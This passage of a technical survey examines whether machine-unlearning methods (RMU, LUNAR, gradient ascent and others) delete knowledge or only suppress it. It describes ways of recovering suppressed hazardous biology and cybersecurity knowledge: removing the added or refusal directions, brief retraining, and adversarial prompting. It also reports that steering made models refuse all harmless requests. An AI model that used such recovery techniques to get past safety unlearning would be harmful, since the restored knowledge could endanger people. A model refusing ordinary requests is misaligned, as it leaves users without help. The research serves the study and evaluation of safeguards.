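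To test an unlearned model, the researchers showed it and the original model the same image and moved each chosen feature towards the original's value:

$$\hat{z}_j = z_j^{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,\big(z_j^{\text{original}} - z_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

They then let the unlearned model finish its computation. If it recognized the class again, they took this as a sign that its knowledge of the class had been suppressed. The table shows the highest accuracy after restoration at layer 8, 9 or 10.

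| Method | What it does | Birds recognised after restoration | Gas pumps recognised after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Fine-tunes the pretrained model on the other classes | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Finetune | Trains the original further on the other classes | 94.0% | 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | Gradient ascent on the class, ordinary training on the rest | 100% | 82.0% |
| RandomLabel | Trains on random labels for the class | 100% | 99.8% |
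| SCRUB | Moves predictions for the class away from the original's | 100% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | Random labels, updating only the most relevant weights | 96.3% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | Finetune with a penalty that shrinks weights | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| UNSIR | Trains on harmful noise, then repairs the damage | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter most for the class | 48.3% | 38.6% |
| CF-K | Trains only the last layers on the other classes | 27.2% | 0.2% |
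| Bad-T | Imitates an untrained network on the class | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | Resets the last layers and retrains them on the other classes | 0% | 0% |

Before restoration, most of these models recognised almost none of the forgotten class, though Finetune still recognised 46.9% of the birds. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress the class, that EU-K deletes it, and that SSD, CF-K and Bad-T come closer to deletion than the rest.

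The result for Retrain undermines this interpretation, because Retrain is the standard for the other methods and looks as suppressed as nearly any of them. Jang and colleagues attribute this to useful features the model had already learned from a much larger image collection before fine-tuning. This is plausible, but it means a high score doesn't show that unlearning failed to match retraining. The formula also overshoots. If a feature is 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the restored value is 15.5. As with copied coefficients in language models, the original model supplies the signal, and the test mainly shows whether the later layers can use it.

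A score of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. EU-K replaces the last layers with new ones that never learn the forgotten class, and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The earlier layers may represent birds exactly as before, even though the new layers cannot recognise them. This would be what the researchers meant by suppression, an intact representation with a broken readout.

Sparse autoencoders add some uncertainty. Jang and colleagues note that the features depend on the training settings, and that other researchers have extracted features even from networks with random weights. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a feature can look specific to the forget set when its direction is not. In its example, the encoder sets negative values to zero. If a direction has a value of 1 on forget-set text and −3 on retain-set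 text, the feature is active only on the forget set, but removing the direction takes nine times as much squared length from the retain-set states as from the forget-set states. The same mismatch appeared in a language model that generates text in several passes, at two of the three stages measured. This is less of a concern for the image classifiers, because other classes were little affected when Jang and colleagues switched their features off.

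### A feature below the threshold

In a small enough network, researchers can track a suppressed feature exactly. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a network to compress 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstruct all 16. Each output is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant (the bias), with negative results set to zero by an activation function called ReLU. The researchers then trained the network to stop outputting one feature, B, without changing the encoder, which produces the four numbers.

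For an input that contains only B at strength $m$, the output for B is

$$\hat{x}_B = \max(0,\; q\,m + b)$$

where $q$ is the effect of B on its own output and $b$ is the bias. Suppose $q$ is 0.5 and training has lowered the bias to −0.6. Strengths between 0.2 and 1 then give sums between −0.5 and −0.1, and ReLU turns them all into zero. The sums still rise with the strength of B. With a bias of −0.05, the outputs would range from 0.05 to 0.45.

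The researchers restored the old bias and measured how often an input with B received a higher output than one without it, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. In 100 networks where B and another feature, A, pointed in opposite directions along the same line, this raised the score from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs with B.

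This test needs inputs without B. When the researchers removed the minus sign from the negative sums instead of restoring the bias, the output for B grew, but the score fell to 0.159. The network responded most strongly when B was absent. Jang and colleagues report restored accuracy only on images of the forgotten class, so their main results can't rule out this kind of false recovery.

Restoring the bias worked less well, or not at all, in other versions of the network:

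| Network | Before suppression | After suppression | Bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encoder, A and B opposed | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| The same with an extra trainable layer | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| The same with a smooth activation | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Encoder learned first, then fixed | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Encoder trained during suppression | 0.853 | – | 0.501 |

With an extra layer, suppression changed more than the final bias, so restoring the bias alone did little. With GELU, a smooth activation that does not cut off negative values, the outputs for B became small but kept their order, so there was no ranking to recover. Training the encoder during suppression caused a deeper change. The vector that carries B into the four numbers shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023.

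Samanta and colleagues traced much of this shrinkage to training on the other 15 outputs. B occurs independently of the other features, so its contribution to the shared numbers only adds error to their outputs. Training only those outputs, with no loss on B's own, shrank B's vector to 0.0025. When B never occurred in the training inputs, its vector stayed at exactly 0.2. If language models behave similarly, training on a retain set that never mentions the forgotten subject would not shrink the subject's representation in this way. The researchers don't extend their results to language models, whose features are neither independent nor known in advance.

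Some of B remained even after the encoder had changed. A linear probe scored 0.511, close to chance, but a probe built from many small decision trees scored 0.722. The remaining signal was so weak that a little random noise reduced the tree-based probe's score to 0.502.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe and the model's own readout can give different answers because they read different directions of the same hidden state. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found this in ordinary training, without unlearning. Early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, a probe could detect from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model used that information to choose the verb. In a smaller Pythia model, replacing an early readout with the one from the end of training raised accuracy on this task from 80.0% to 92.5%, so the hidden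 states contained information that the model had not yet learned to use fully.

If a trained probe can extract a fact from an unlearned model, that doesn't show that the model's own later layers would ever extract it, or that they did before unlearning. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes too.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used a probe and also tested whether the model uses the direction that the probe finds. This direction is the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answer options, over questions that the model knows. The probe uses it to identify which option the model recognises as correct on other questions. Adding the direction to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9b choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions,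 so Gemma uses the direction at least to some extent when it chooses an answer.

The probe identified the right answer 85% of the time when a model had learned to hide what it knew, and about 30% of the time on questions the model had never been able to answer. After RMU, the probe's accuracy fell to that lower level, and after NPO it fell most of the way there. This is evidence against the view that unlearning breaks only the last step of producing an answer, because unlearning weakened the recognition signal that deliberate hiding had left intact.

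Dingeto's result seems to contradict the strong leakage that Reisizadeh and colleagues found in RMU, possibly because the two probes measure different things. Dingeto tests whether the model still marks the right option when shown it. Reisizadeh and colleagues train a new probe on the forget set, and this probe can pick up information in a form the model no longer uses, or learn some of the answers itself. RMU could therefore destroy the signal the model relies on while leaving enough information for a newly trained probe. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning may bring some of the knowledge back, and other models relearn quickly even when probes detect nothing.

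## Directions that block knowledge, and how far they resemble refusal

RMU trains a model to give every token of forget-set text the same hidden state, a random vector $u$ stretched to length $c$. When the training works, the hidden state at the chosen layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{\ell}(x) = c\,u + \varepsilon$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is small, and it is the only part that still depends on the prompt $x$.

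Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues work out what this does to the next word in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. Write $g$ for all the layers after $\ell$, $W$ for the output matrix and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $cu$. The scores for the next word are then approximately

$$W g(cu + \varepsilon) \approx W g(cu) + W J \varepsilon$$

The first term is the same for every forget-set prompt, so a question about viruses and a question about malware start from the same list of word scores. Their scores differ only because of the second term. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise, as the researchers assume, the scores vary randomly around that list, and nothing favours the right word.

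The researchers expected this to lower the model's confidence. They gave Zephyr-7B and its RMU version 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, and recorded the highest word score at each of 30 generated tokens. The RMU model's highest scores were generally lower. This measurement matters more than the derivation, because the derivation would also allow the fixed list to favour one word strongly. The measurement is still indirect, because a lower top score means a lower probability only if the other scores don't fall with it.

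GA and NPO block answers in almost the opposite way to RMU. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the scores models gave to possible first tokens of their answers to WMDP's biology questions. After GA and NPO, a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant, scored very high and took nearly all the probability. After RMU, the scores stayed in a lower range, as in the original model.

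The formula also explains why RMU models resist automated searches for adversarial prompts. These searches use gradients to find which changes to the prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. The output of an RMU model hardly depends on the prompt, so the gradients are close to zero and give the search no guidance. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

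### What the steering coefficient does

The steering coefficient $c$ determines how far the random vector outweighs whatever else is left in the hidden state. Suppose training leaves a remainder of length 2 at right angles to $u$. The cosine similarity between the hidden state and $u$ is then

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + 4}}$$

which is 0.45 for $c = 1$ and 0.98 for $c = 10$. Huu-Tien and colleagues found the same trend at layer 7 of Zephyr. As they raised $c$ from 1 to 10, the similarities moved towards 1. Accuracy on WMDP fell further with a larger $c$, but so did accuracy on MMLU.

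A value of $c$ that works at one layer may fail at another. With $c = 6.5$ and Wikipedia text as the retain set, RMU worked when it targeted layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the hidden states of forget-set text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and their length did not change. Later layers were also less sensitive to added noise, so blocking knowledge there requires a longer vector.

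Adaptive RMU, the researchers' solution, sets the target's length to a fixed multiple of the hidden state's original length; they used five. At layer 7, it lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU and 63.7% for the original model. MMLU accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for ordinary RMU and 58.1% for the original. The advantage was larger at layers 11 to 31, where Adaptive RMU left average biology accuracy 15.6% lower than ordinary RMU did.

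### Removing the added vector

In 2024, a few months after RMU appeared, two researchers compared an RMU version of Zephyr with the original model layer by layer. On hazardous questions, the two models' hidden states were similar up to the layer that RMU targets and very different from there on. The RMU model's hidden states also became much longer at that layer. The RMU model replied with line breaks and disconnected words. The researchers attribute this to a large, meaningless vector that overwhelms everything else in the residual stream.

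The length of the added vector matters because each layer in such models rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. If the useful content has length 2 and the added vector has length 10 and is at right angles to it, rescaling reduces the content to about a fifth of its normal strength, since $2/\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.196$.

The researchers then removed the two directions RMU had added, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, by setting every hidden state's components along them to zero. The model wrote coherent text again, and its hidden states became much more like the original model's. It regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on the cybersecurity questions. For example, a model whose accuracy had dropped from 64% to 29% would score about 54% after regaining 71% of the loss.

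Removing the direction deletes $cu$ from the hidden state and leaves most of $\varepsilon$. The recovered answers must have come from $\varepsilon$, so it still contains much of what the model had computed about the question and can't be the structureless noise that the derivation assumes.

The recovery was incomplete, so the two researchers concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the added vector, and a deeper part that remains when that vector is removed. The model now gave a fluent but wrong answer to one question that the original model had answered correctly. They suspected that the deeper part lies in the value vectors, the only weights that RMU changes. A value vector that is active on hazardous text probably supplied useful facts before unlearning, and bending it towards $u$ would destroy that contribution. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive. The test of recovery may also account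 for part of the shortfall, because one average direction will not exactly match the shift on every prompt.

A model can score close to chance on a subject while everything it knew about that subject is still in its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects hidden states while the model runs and changes no weights. It lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, but its MMLU accuracy only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Such blocks are not unique to RMU, since reversing a single shift per layer also restored forgotten facts across languages in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*.

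### Whether the choice of direction matters

According to *Beyond Forgetting*, Li and colleagues think that RMU works by making hidden states longer and that no particular direction is needed. RMU failed at layers where the hidden states were already longer than its target, which supports the claim about length.

To test the direction separately, *Beyond Forgetting* replaces the random vector with one that represents a concept. A linear probe learns to distinguish two kinds of prompt, such as true and false answers, and its normalised weights become the concept vector $v$. Training then moves the hidden states of forget-set text towards

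$$h_{\text{ref}}(x) + c\,v$$

where $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's hidden state. The table compares this with adding a random vector in the same way. All figures are percentages. The refusal result is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the others are for Zephyr, and the original models scored 58.7% and 54.4% on WMDP.

| Concept | WMDP, random vector | WMDP, concept vector | Side effect measured | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
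|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 25.6 | 28.2 | Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Positive sentiment | 25.4 | 26.5 | Negative reviews judged positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| Naming a country's capital | 25.9 | 27.4 | Capitals given without being asked for | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| Refusal | 34.0 | 31.8 | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |

The choice of direction had little effect on how much the model forgot, but a large effect on its other behavior. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reached a similar result with another method, which redirected a forgotten concept towards a different concept, towards rejection or towards noise. All three worked, though noise was slightly less effective. So Li and colleagues' view may be roughly right about forgetting but not account for the side effects.

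Those side effects reached well beyond the forget set, as the harmless requests that Llama refused had nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity. The refusals may have spread so far because the retain set was Wikipedia text, which contained no examples of ordinary requests on which to preserve the model's behaviour.

The direction also has to stay the same during training. When the researchers drew a new random vector at every step, Zephyr's WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, and its hidden states kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original's. With a fixed vector, the score fell to 26.5% and the similarity to 0.11. A squared loss whose target keeps changing pulls the model towards the average target. If the vectors point evenly in all directions, that average is zero, which leaves the original hidden state as the best solution.

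RMU's random vectors point in similar directions because their entries all lie between 0 and 1. Two high-dimensional vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, while vectors drawn evenly from all directions would be almost perpendicular. Success with several of RMU's random vectors would therefore be weak evidence that any direction works. The concept vectors provide a better test because they come from a different procedure and still cause forgetting.

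### The refusal direction

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests before any unlearning. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024) traced this behaviour to one direction in the residual stream, the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, with the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that this was unethical.

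The researchers found such a direction in several families of open models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They don't claim to know what it represents. It could be refusal itself, or a concept such as harm or danger that leads to refusal.

One direction that blocks otherwise intact abilities closely resembles what RMU adds, which suggests the hypothesis that unlearning is learned refusal. On this view, the unlearned model still retrieves the fact, but training has made the topic activate the existing refusal direction, as forbidden topics do, and this blocks the answer. If so, unlearned models should decline questions about the forget set, and removing the refusal direction should restore the answers.

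When Gu and colleagues asked an RMU model open questions on WMDP's biology topics, it usually invented an answer. It declined or expressed uncertainty on 1.4% of the questions, less often than the original model (1.9%).

GA and NPO training apparently taught models to avoid the first four answer positions in multiple-choice questions, rather than to express ignorance. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the models chose it very often, but they chose the fifth option almost as often when it contained an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

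### Six unlearned models

An August 2026 study tested the other prediction on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to forget the WMDP biology material. The methods were RMU, NPO, GradDiff, IDK-AP, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU. IDK-AP trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU are variants of RMU and NPO that add a term meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning.

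The test makes sense only if a model still refuses harmful requests and has a direction that controls those refusals. Only the ILU-RMU model met both conditions. Removing its refusal direction lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 98% to 0%, but its accuracy on the biology questions did not improve. The 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points. In this model, then, refusal and forgetting depend on different mechanisms.

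None of the other five models allowed a clean test. In the RMU model, removing the best candidate direction stopped only some of the refusals. The GradDiff model and both NPO models wrote such broken text that refusal was hard to measure or interpret. The IDK-AP model refused none of the harmful requests, although the original model had refused 98% of them. This is surprising because IDK-AP teaches a model to decline, and it suggests that saying "I don't know" and refusing to help are separate behaviours.

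In a test similar to the 2024 analysis of RMU, the researcher also removed a forget-specific direction, the one along which unlearning had shifted the hidden states of biology text. In a separate experiment, the researcher briefly trained each model on school-level maths problems, which contain no biology. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

| Method | Biology after unlearning | Forget-specific direction removed | Share of the loss recovered | Biology after maths training | MMLU before and after maths training |
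|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% | 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% | 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% | 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% | 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | no confirmed recovery | – | 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed recovery | – | 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |

Removing other directions, including random ones, produced no significant recovery, and MMLU scores stayed flat, so the gains were specific to the forgotten topic. The figures for NPO and IDK-AP are somewhat inflated because each is the best of 16 versions of the test. GradDiff's improvement after maths training was probably a general repair, since its MMLU score more than doubled.

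The RMU result casts doubt on how deep the deeper part identified in 2024 was. After training on maths, the RMU model regained about 92% of its lost accuracy, although the maths data could not have taught it any virology. Most of the knowledge that removing the added direction did not recover must therefore also have been in the weights. The comparison is approximate because the two analyses used different models.

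IDK-AP is the method most like refusal, yet its model regained little of its lost accuracy in either experiment. If the model still had the knowledge and had only learned to give a stock reply, we would expect a larger recovery. The recovery may have been small because IDK-AP damaged the model more generally, as its MMLU score was only 47.3%, compared with 62.5% for RMU. The method's block may also be more complicated than a single direction.

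Accuracy alone overstates the recovery. The NPO model's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but it still wrote incoherent text whatever the question. The researcher also read samples of the RMU and ILU-RMU models' explanations for answers that removing the direction had corrected. Only 40% and 47% of these explanations, respectively, supported the chosen option. The rest contradicted it, made no sense or gave no support for it.

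The RMU model also reasoned poorly on questions it had answered correctly both before and after the direction was removed. On these, 37% of its explanations were contradictory or incoherent, the same share as for the newly correct answers. The original model's figure was about 7%. The newly correct answers differed in that, for a further 23% of them, the model chose the right letter but wrote nothing to support it. The samples were small, so these percentages are rough.

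The multiple-choice format also limits what the refusal test could have found. The score depends on which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would answer an open question with an apology. A model that had learned only to apologise would therefore keep a high score. Gu and colleagues saw this in their IDK-AP model, which declined many open questions but still often picked the right option. The low scores after RMU already suggested that something other than ordinary refusal had caused them.

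### Steering towards "I cannot answer"

LUNAR makes refusal the goal. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, move the forget set towards internal states in which the model already admits that it can't answer. They collect reference prompts that produce such replies. These are either harmful requests, which trigger the safety training, or questions about invented things, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name. If $a(x)$ is the output of the MLP at the chosen layer and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of reference prompts, the unlearning vector is the difference between two averages:

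$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} a(x)$$

Training then pushes the MLP's output towards $a(x) + r$ for the forget set and keeps it at $a(x)$ for the retain set. It changes only the matrix of value vectors in that layer. When harmful requests are the reference, $r$ is constructed like the refusal direction, but with the forget set in place of harmless requests.

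RMU gives all forget-set text the same target, while LUNAR adds the same vector to each prompt's own output. LUNAR therefore preserves the differences between prompts, which helps explain why a LUNAR model can refuse in terms that fit the question. When asked about a contract between two invented companies, the model named both companies and said it could not determine the contract's effective date. LUNAR can't count as removal, because its target includes the original output and it changes only one weight matrix.

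The researchers tested whether the forgotten answers would return if they bypassed the edited layers or reversed the shift. They used PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts, and scored the overlap between the model's words and the correct answers, with 1 being a complete match. Bypassing the edited layers raised the overlap from 0.007 to 0.117 in Llama2-7B, and the researchers attribute much of this to chance matches. Reversing the shift left the overlap at zero in Llama2 and Gemma and raised it to 0.160 in Qwen2. The researchers suggest that training never reaches the target exactly, so subtracting the shift does not restore the original state. In later tests by Kim and colleagues, LUNAR's forgetting looked weaker on reworded questions, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure.

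LUNAR also leaves much more accuracy on WMDP than RMU usually does. Kim and colleagues found that it lowered Zephyr's score on the biology questions only from 64.7% to 55.3%, while RMU lowered it to 45.2%. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports a fall from 76.3% to 62.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. We would expect this if the block resembles refusal, because a multiple-choice test gives the model no chance to decline. But the shift may instead transfer badly to questions because the WMDP forget set consists of documents.

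Other methods now also steer towards refusal. Gu and colleagues retrained an RMU model, replacing the random vector with a refusal vector derived from 20 prompts that the RMU model had declined. The retrained model declined 60.9% of the open biology questions, and when asked twice, it declined 45.4% of them both times. Training the RMU model on "I don't know" answers instead gave a similar refusal rate of 63.4%, but that model declined only 26.2% of the questions both times. *ASRU* (2026) applies the idea to models that accept images, and finds its direction by comparing images the model has never seen with those in the forget set.

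Whether a refusal is the right result depends on what unlearning is for. Shen and colleagues assume that a never-taught model would say it can't answer, but theirs gave a wrong date for the contract. Their main score combines overlap with the forgotten answers and loss of retained ones, so lower is better. The never-taught model scored 34.1 and LUNAR scored 7.8. Since LUNAR scored better than the model it is supposed to approximate, the score must measure something other than resemblance to that model.

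Kim and colleagues see refusal as a departure from the goal of behaving as if the model had never seen the data. Gu and colleagues consider an honest refusal better than an invented answer, which could mislead the user. Gu and colleagues' argument is persuasive for dangerous knowledge, but less so for requests to delete someone's personal data. If a model invents answers about most unknown people but declines to discuss one in particular, the refusal is a sign that this person's data was once in the training set.

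## Comparing the unlearned model's representations with the original and with a never-taught model

Probes and steering test whether a model still holds particular facts. A broader approach is to run two models on the same inputs and measure how much their hidden states differ overall. This doesn't require a list of correct answers, but the result depends on the measure and on which model is the reference.

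### What the measures detect and miss

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Let $X$ hold one model's hidden states at a layer, with a row for each input, and let $Y$ hold the other's. After subtracting each column's average, the table $K = XX^\top$ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and $K' = YY^\top$ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

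$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K'_{ij})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and uniform scaling. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *POUR* that networks trained from different random starting weights often learn equivalent representations in rotated coordinates, so a useful measure should ignore rotation.

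But CKA can also stay high when a model has changed in ways that matter. It subtracts the averages, so it doesn't detect a shift that is the same for every input. If LUNAR reached its target exactly, it would add the same vector to every forget-set output of one MLP, and CKA for those outputs would still be 1. Directions with little variation also have very little effect on CKA. Suppose hidden states vary along two directions, with variances of 10 and 1. Deleting the second direction gives a CKA of $\sqrt{100/101}$, or 0.995. In the vision-language model LLaVA, Balaji and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.95 on images after unlearning from text, although the success rate of harmful image prompts had fallen from 86% to 1%.

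*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) combines CKA with measures based on principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. One of these measures, PCA similarity, is the cosine between the two models' first principal components. It can drop after a small change if the states vary almost equally along the first two components, because the two can then swap order.

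PCA shift tracks the average hidden state instead. Let $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu'_\ell$ be the averages at layer $\ell$ in the original and the changed model, and let $c_{\ell,1}$ and $c_{\ell,2}$ be the original's first two components. The mean PCA distance over $L$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sqrt{\big(c_{\ell,1}\cdot(\mu'_\ell-\mu_\ell)\big)^2+\big(c_{\ell,2}\cdot(\mu'_\ell-\mu_\ell)\big)^2}$$

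If the average representation moves by 3 along the first component and 4 along the second, the distance at that layer is 5, regardless of changes in the thousands of other directions. The measure can detect a uniform shift that CKA misses, but changes that move different inputs in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

Fisher information describes the weights. For a weight $w_i$, it is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the text:

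$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

A high value means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect the predictions. Measuring one weight at a time misses how weights interact, and the value doesn't show what a weight stores.

### Four outcomes of unlearning

Xu and colleagues tested ten methods, including GA, GradDiff, NPO and RMU. Most of their experiments used Yi-6B, with scientific abstracts and computer code as the forget set, or Qwen2.5-7B, with maths problems. A model received either one unlearning request or a sequence of up to 100. The researchers then retrained it briefly, usually on the forget set, and sorted the results into four regimes:

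| | Relearning restores forget-set performance | Relearning fails to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retained performance also collapses | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |
| Retained performance stays about the same | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic (the goal) |

They classified the results of single unlearning requests as reversible and non-catastrophic. On Yi-6B, GA lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate, while CKA with the original stayed near 1 in every layer. Relearning brought most of the unlearned models back to about 77%. But "non-catastrophic" understates the damage from GA, because GA also lowered retain-set accuracy from 65.5% to between 50% and 54%.

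Long sequences of requests caused much more damage. The table shows results for Yi-6B after 100 GA requests at three learning rates. The PCA distances are averages over four runs, measured on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Retain accuracy after unlearning | PCA distance after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
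| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 14.4% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

All three models had collapsed, but the distance measured before relearning distinguished the two that later recovered from the one that did not. Other measures changed in the same way. At the highest learning rate, CKA fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there, and the Fisher values remained low after relearning.

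The distance is less useful as a general predictor of recovery. In this table, the learning rate predicts recovery just as well. The scale of the distance also differs between models. Qwen3-14B had moved by 25.9 after mild GA while its forget-set accuracy was still 75.2%, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct had moved by only 1.8 when its accuracy reached 0.1%. That Llama model recovered to 73.2%. Another version, unlearned with NPO at a higher learning rate, had moved less (1.3) but recovered only from 20.6% to 43.6%.

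Relearning on the forget set is also an imperfect test of what a model retained, because it teaches the material again. Some relearned models scored up to 83.8%, above the original's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may reorganise representations in a useful way, but extra training on the forget set is a simpler explanation. They did not give a never-taught model the same training, a comparison that would have shown how much of the recovery was new learning.

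After a series of gradient-ascent unlearning requests had reduced Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to zero, training on retain-set text raised it to 75.9%, and training on the same amount of unrelated text raised it to 65.7%. The unrelated text couldn't have taught the model the forget set, but much of the gain may come from recovered general language ability. The forget set contains abstracts and code, so accuracy presumably means the share of tokens predicted correctly. A model that was never taught the forget set can also predict many of its tokens. Kim and colleagues' never-taught model got 61% right on TOFU.

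The collapse also explains why gentler attempts at recovery failed, since a model too damaged to write normal text can't produce a forgotten fact in response to a better prompt. Rounding this GA model's weights to 4 bits, rewording the prompts, using a known jailbreak and supplying five examples from the forget set all left accuracy at 0.03% or less.

### Why damage might compound

To explain why some forgetting is reversible, Xu and colleagues treat unlearning as a small change $E_i$ to the weights $W_i$ of each layer. Leaving out the activation functions, the changed network computes

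$$(W_L+E_L)\cdots(W_1+E_1) = W_L\cdots W_1+\sum_i W_L\cdots E_i\cdots W_1+\sum_{i<j}W_L\cdots E_j\cdots E_i\cdots W_1+\cdots$$

The first sum contains the effect of each layer's change alone. The later terms contain the effects of several changes acting together.

For example, imagine passing the number 1 through 32 layers that each multiply their input by 1. If every multiplier rises by 0.001, the output rises by about 0.0325, and the layers' separate effects account for 0.032 of that. If every multiplier rises by 0.05, the output rises by about 3.76. The separate effects account for only 1.6 of that, and interactions between layers account for the rest.

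Xu and colleagues argue that small or localised changes can ruin the output while leaving the hidden states usable, whereas large changes in many layers cause damage that brief training cannot repair. The expansion shows how damage compounds, but it has no term for relearning, so it can't establish that a small change is easy to reverse or that a large one is permanent. The evidence linking the size of a change to recovery comes from the experiments.

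### A case that resisted limited relearning

The researchers found one apparent example of irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. They combined GradDiff with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights with the most influence on the task, and sent 50 unlearning requests in sequence to Yi-6B. In one run, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and training on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In another run with a higher learning rate, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B also recovered little accuracy when trained on unrelated data.

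The researchers call this forgetting "seemingly" irreversible because they restricted the relearning data. They report no relearning on the forget set for these models, although a tenth of that set was often enough in their main experiments. Training on that tenth restored Yi-6B's accuracy to 67.3% after the GA sequence had reduced it to zero. Unrelated data also helped the collapsed GA model more, but that model had more general damage to repair.

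Retain-set accuracy also fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, so the forgetting was not perfectly targeted. The PCA distances are also hard to interpret. The researchers describe the WAGLE models' forget-set distances as large, but the first run's distance was 11.8, and a GA model recovered fully from a distance of 11.5.

### The right distance in the wrong direction

All of these measurements compare the unlearned model with the original, but unlearning is supposed to produce a model like one that was never taught the forget set. A large change from the original may move the model closer to that target or further from it. A small change may be correct if the never-taught model is also close to the original.

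Le and colleagues compared unlearned image classifiers with both references. Their method, POUR, removes the direction that the final layer uses to recognise a class. If $z$ is an image's feature vector and $w$ is the final layer's weight vector for the class, the new feature vector is

$$z' = z-\frac{w\cdot z}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

A version called POUR-D trains the earlier layers to produce such vectors themselves.

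Their Representation Unlearning Score combines a forgetting value $\Phi$ with $C_R$, the CKA between the unlearned model and the reference on retained classes:

$$\mathrm{RUS} = \frac{2\,\Phi\,C_R}{\Phi+C_R}$$

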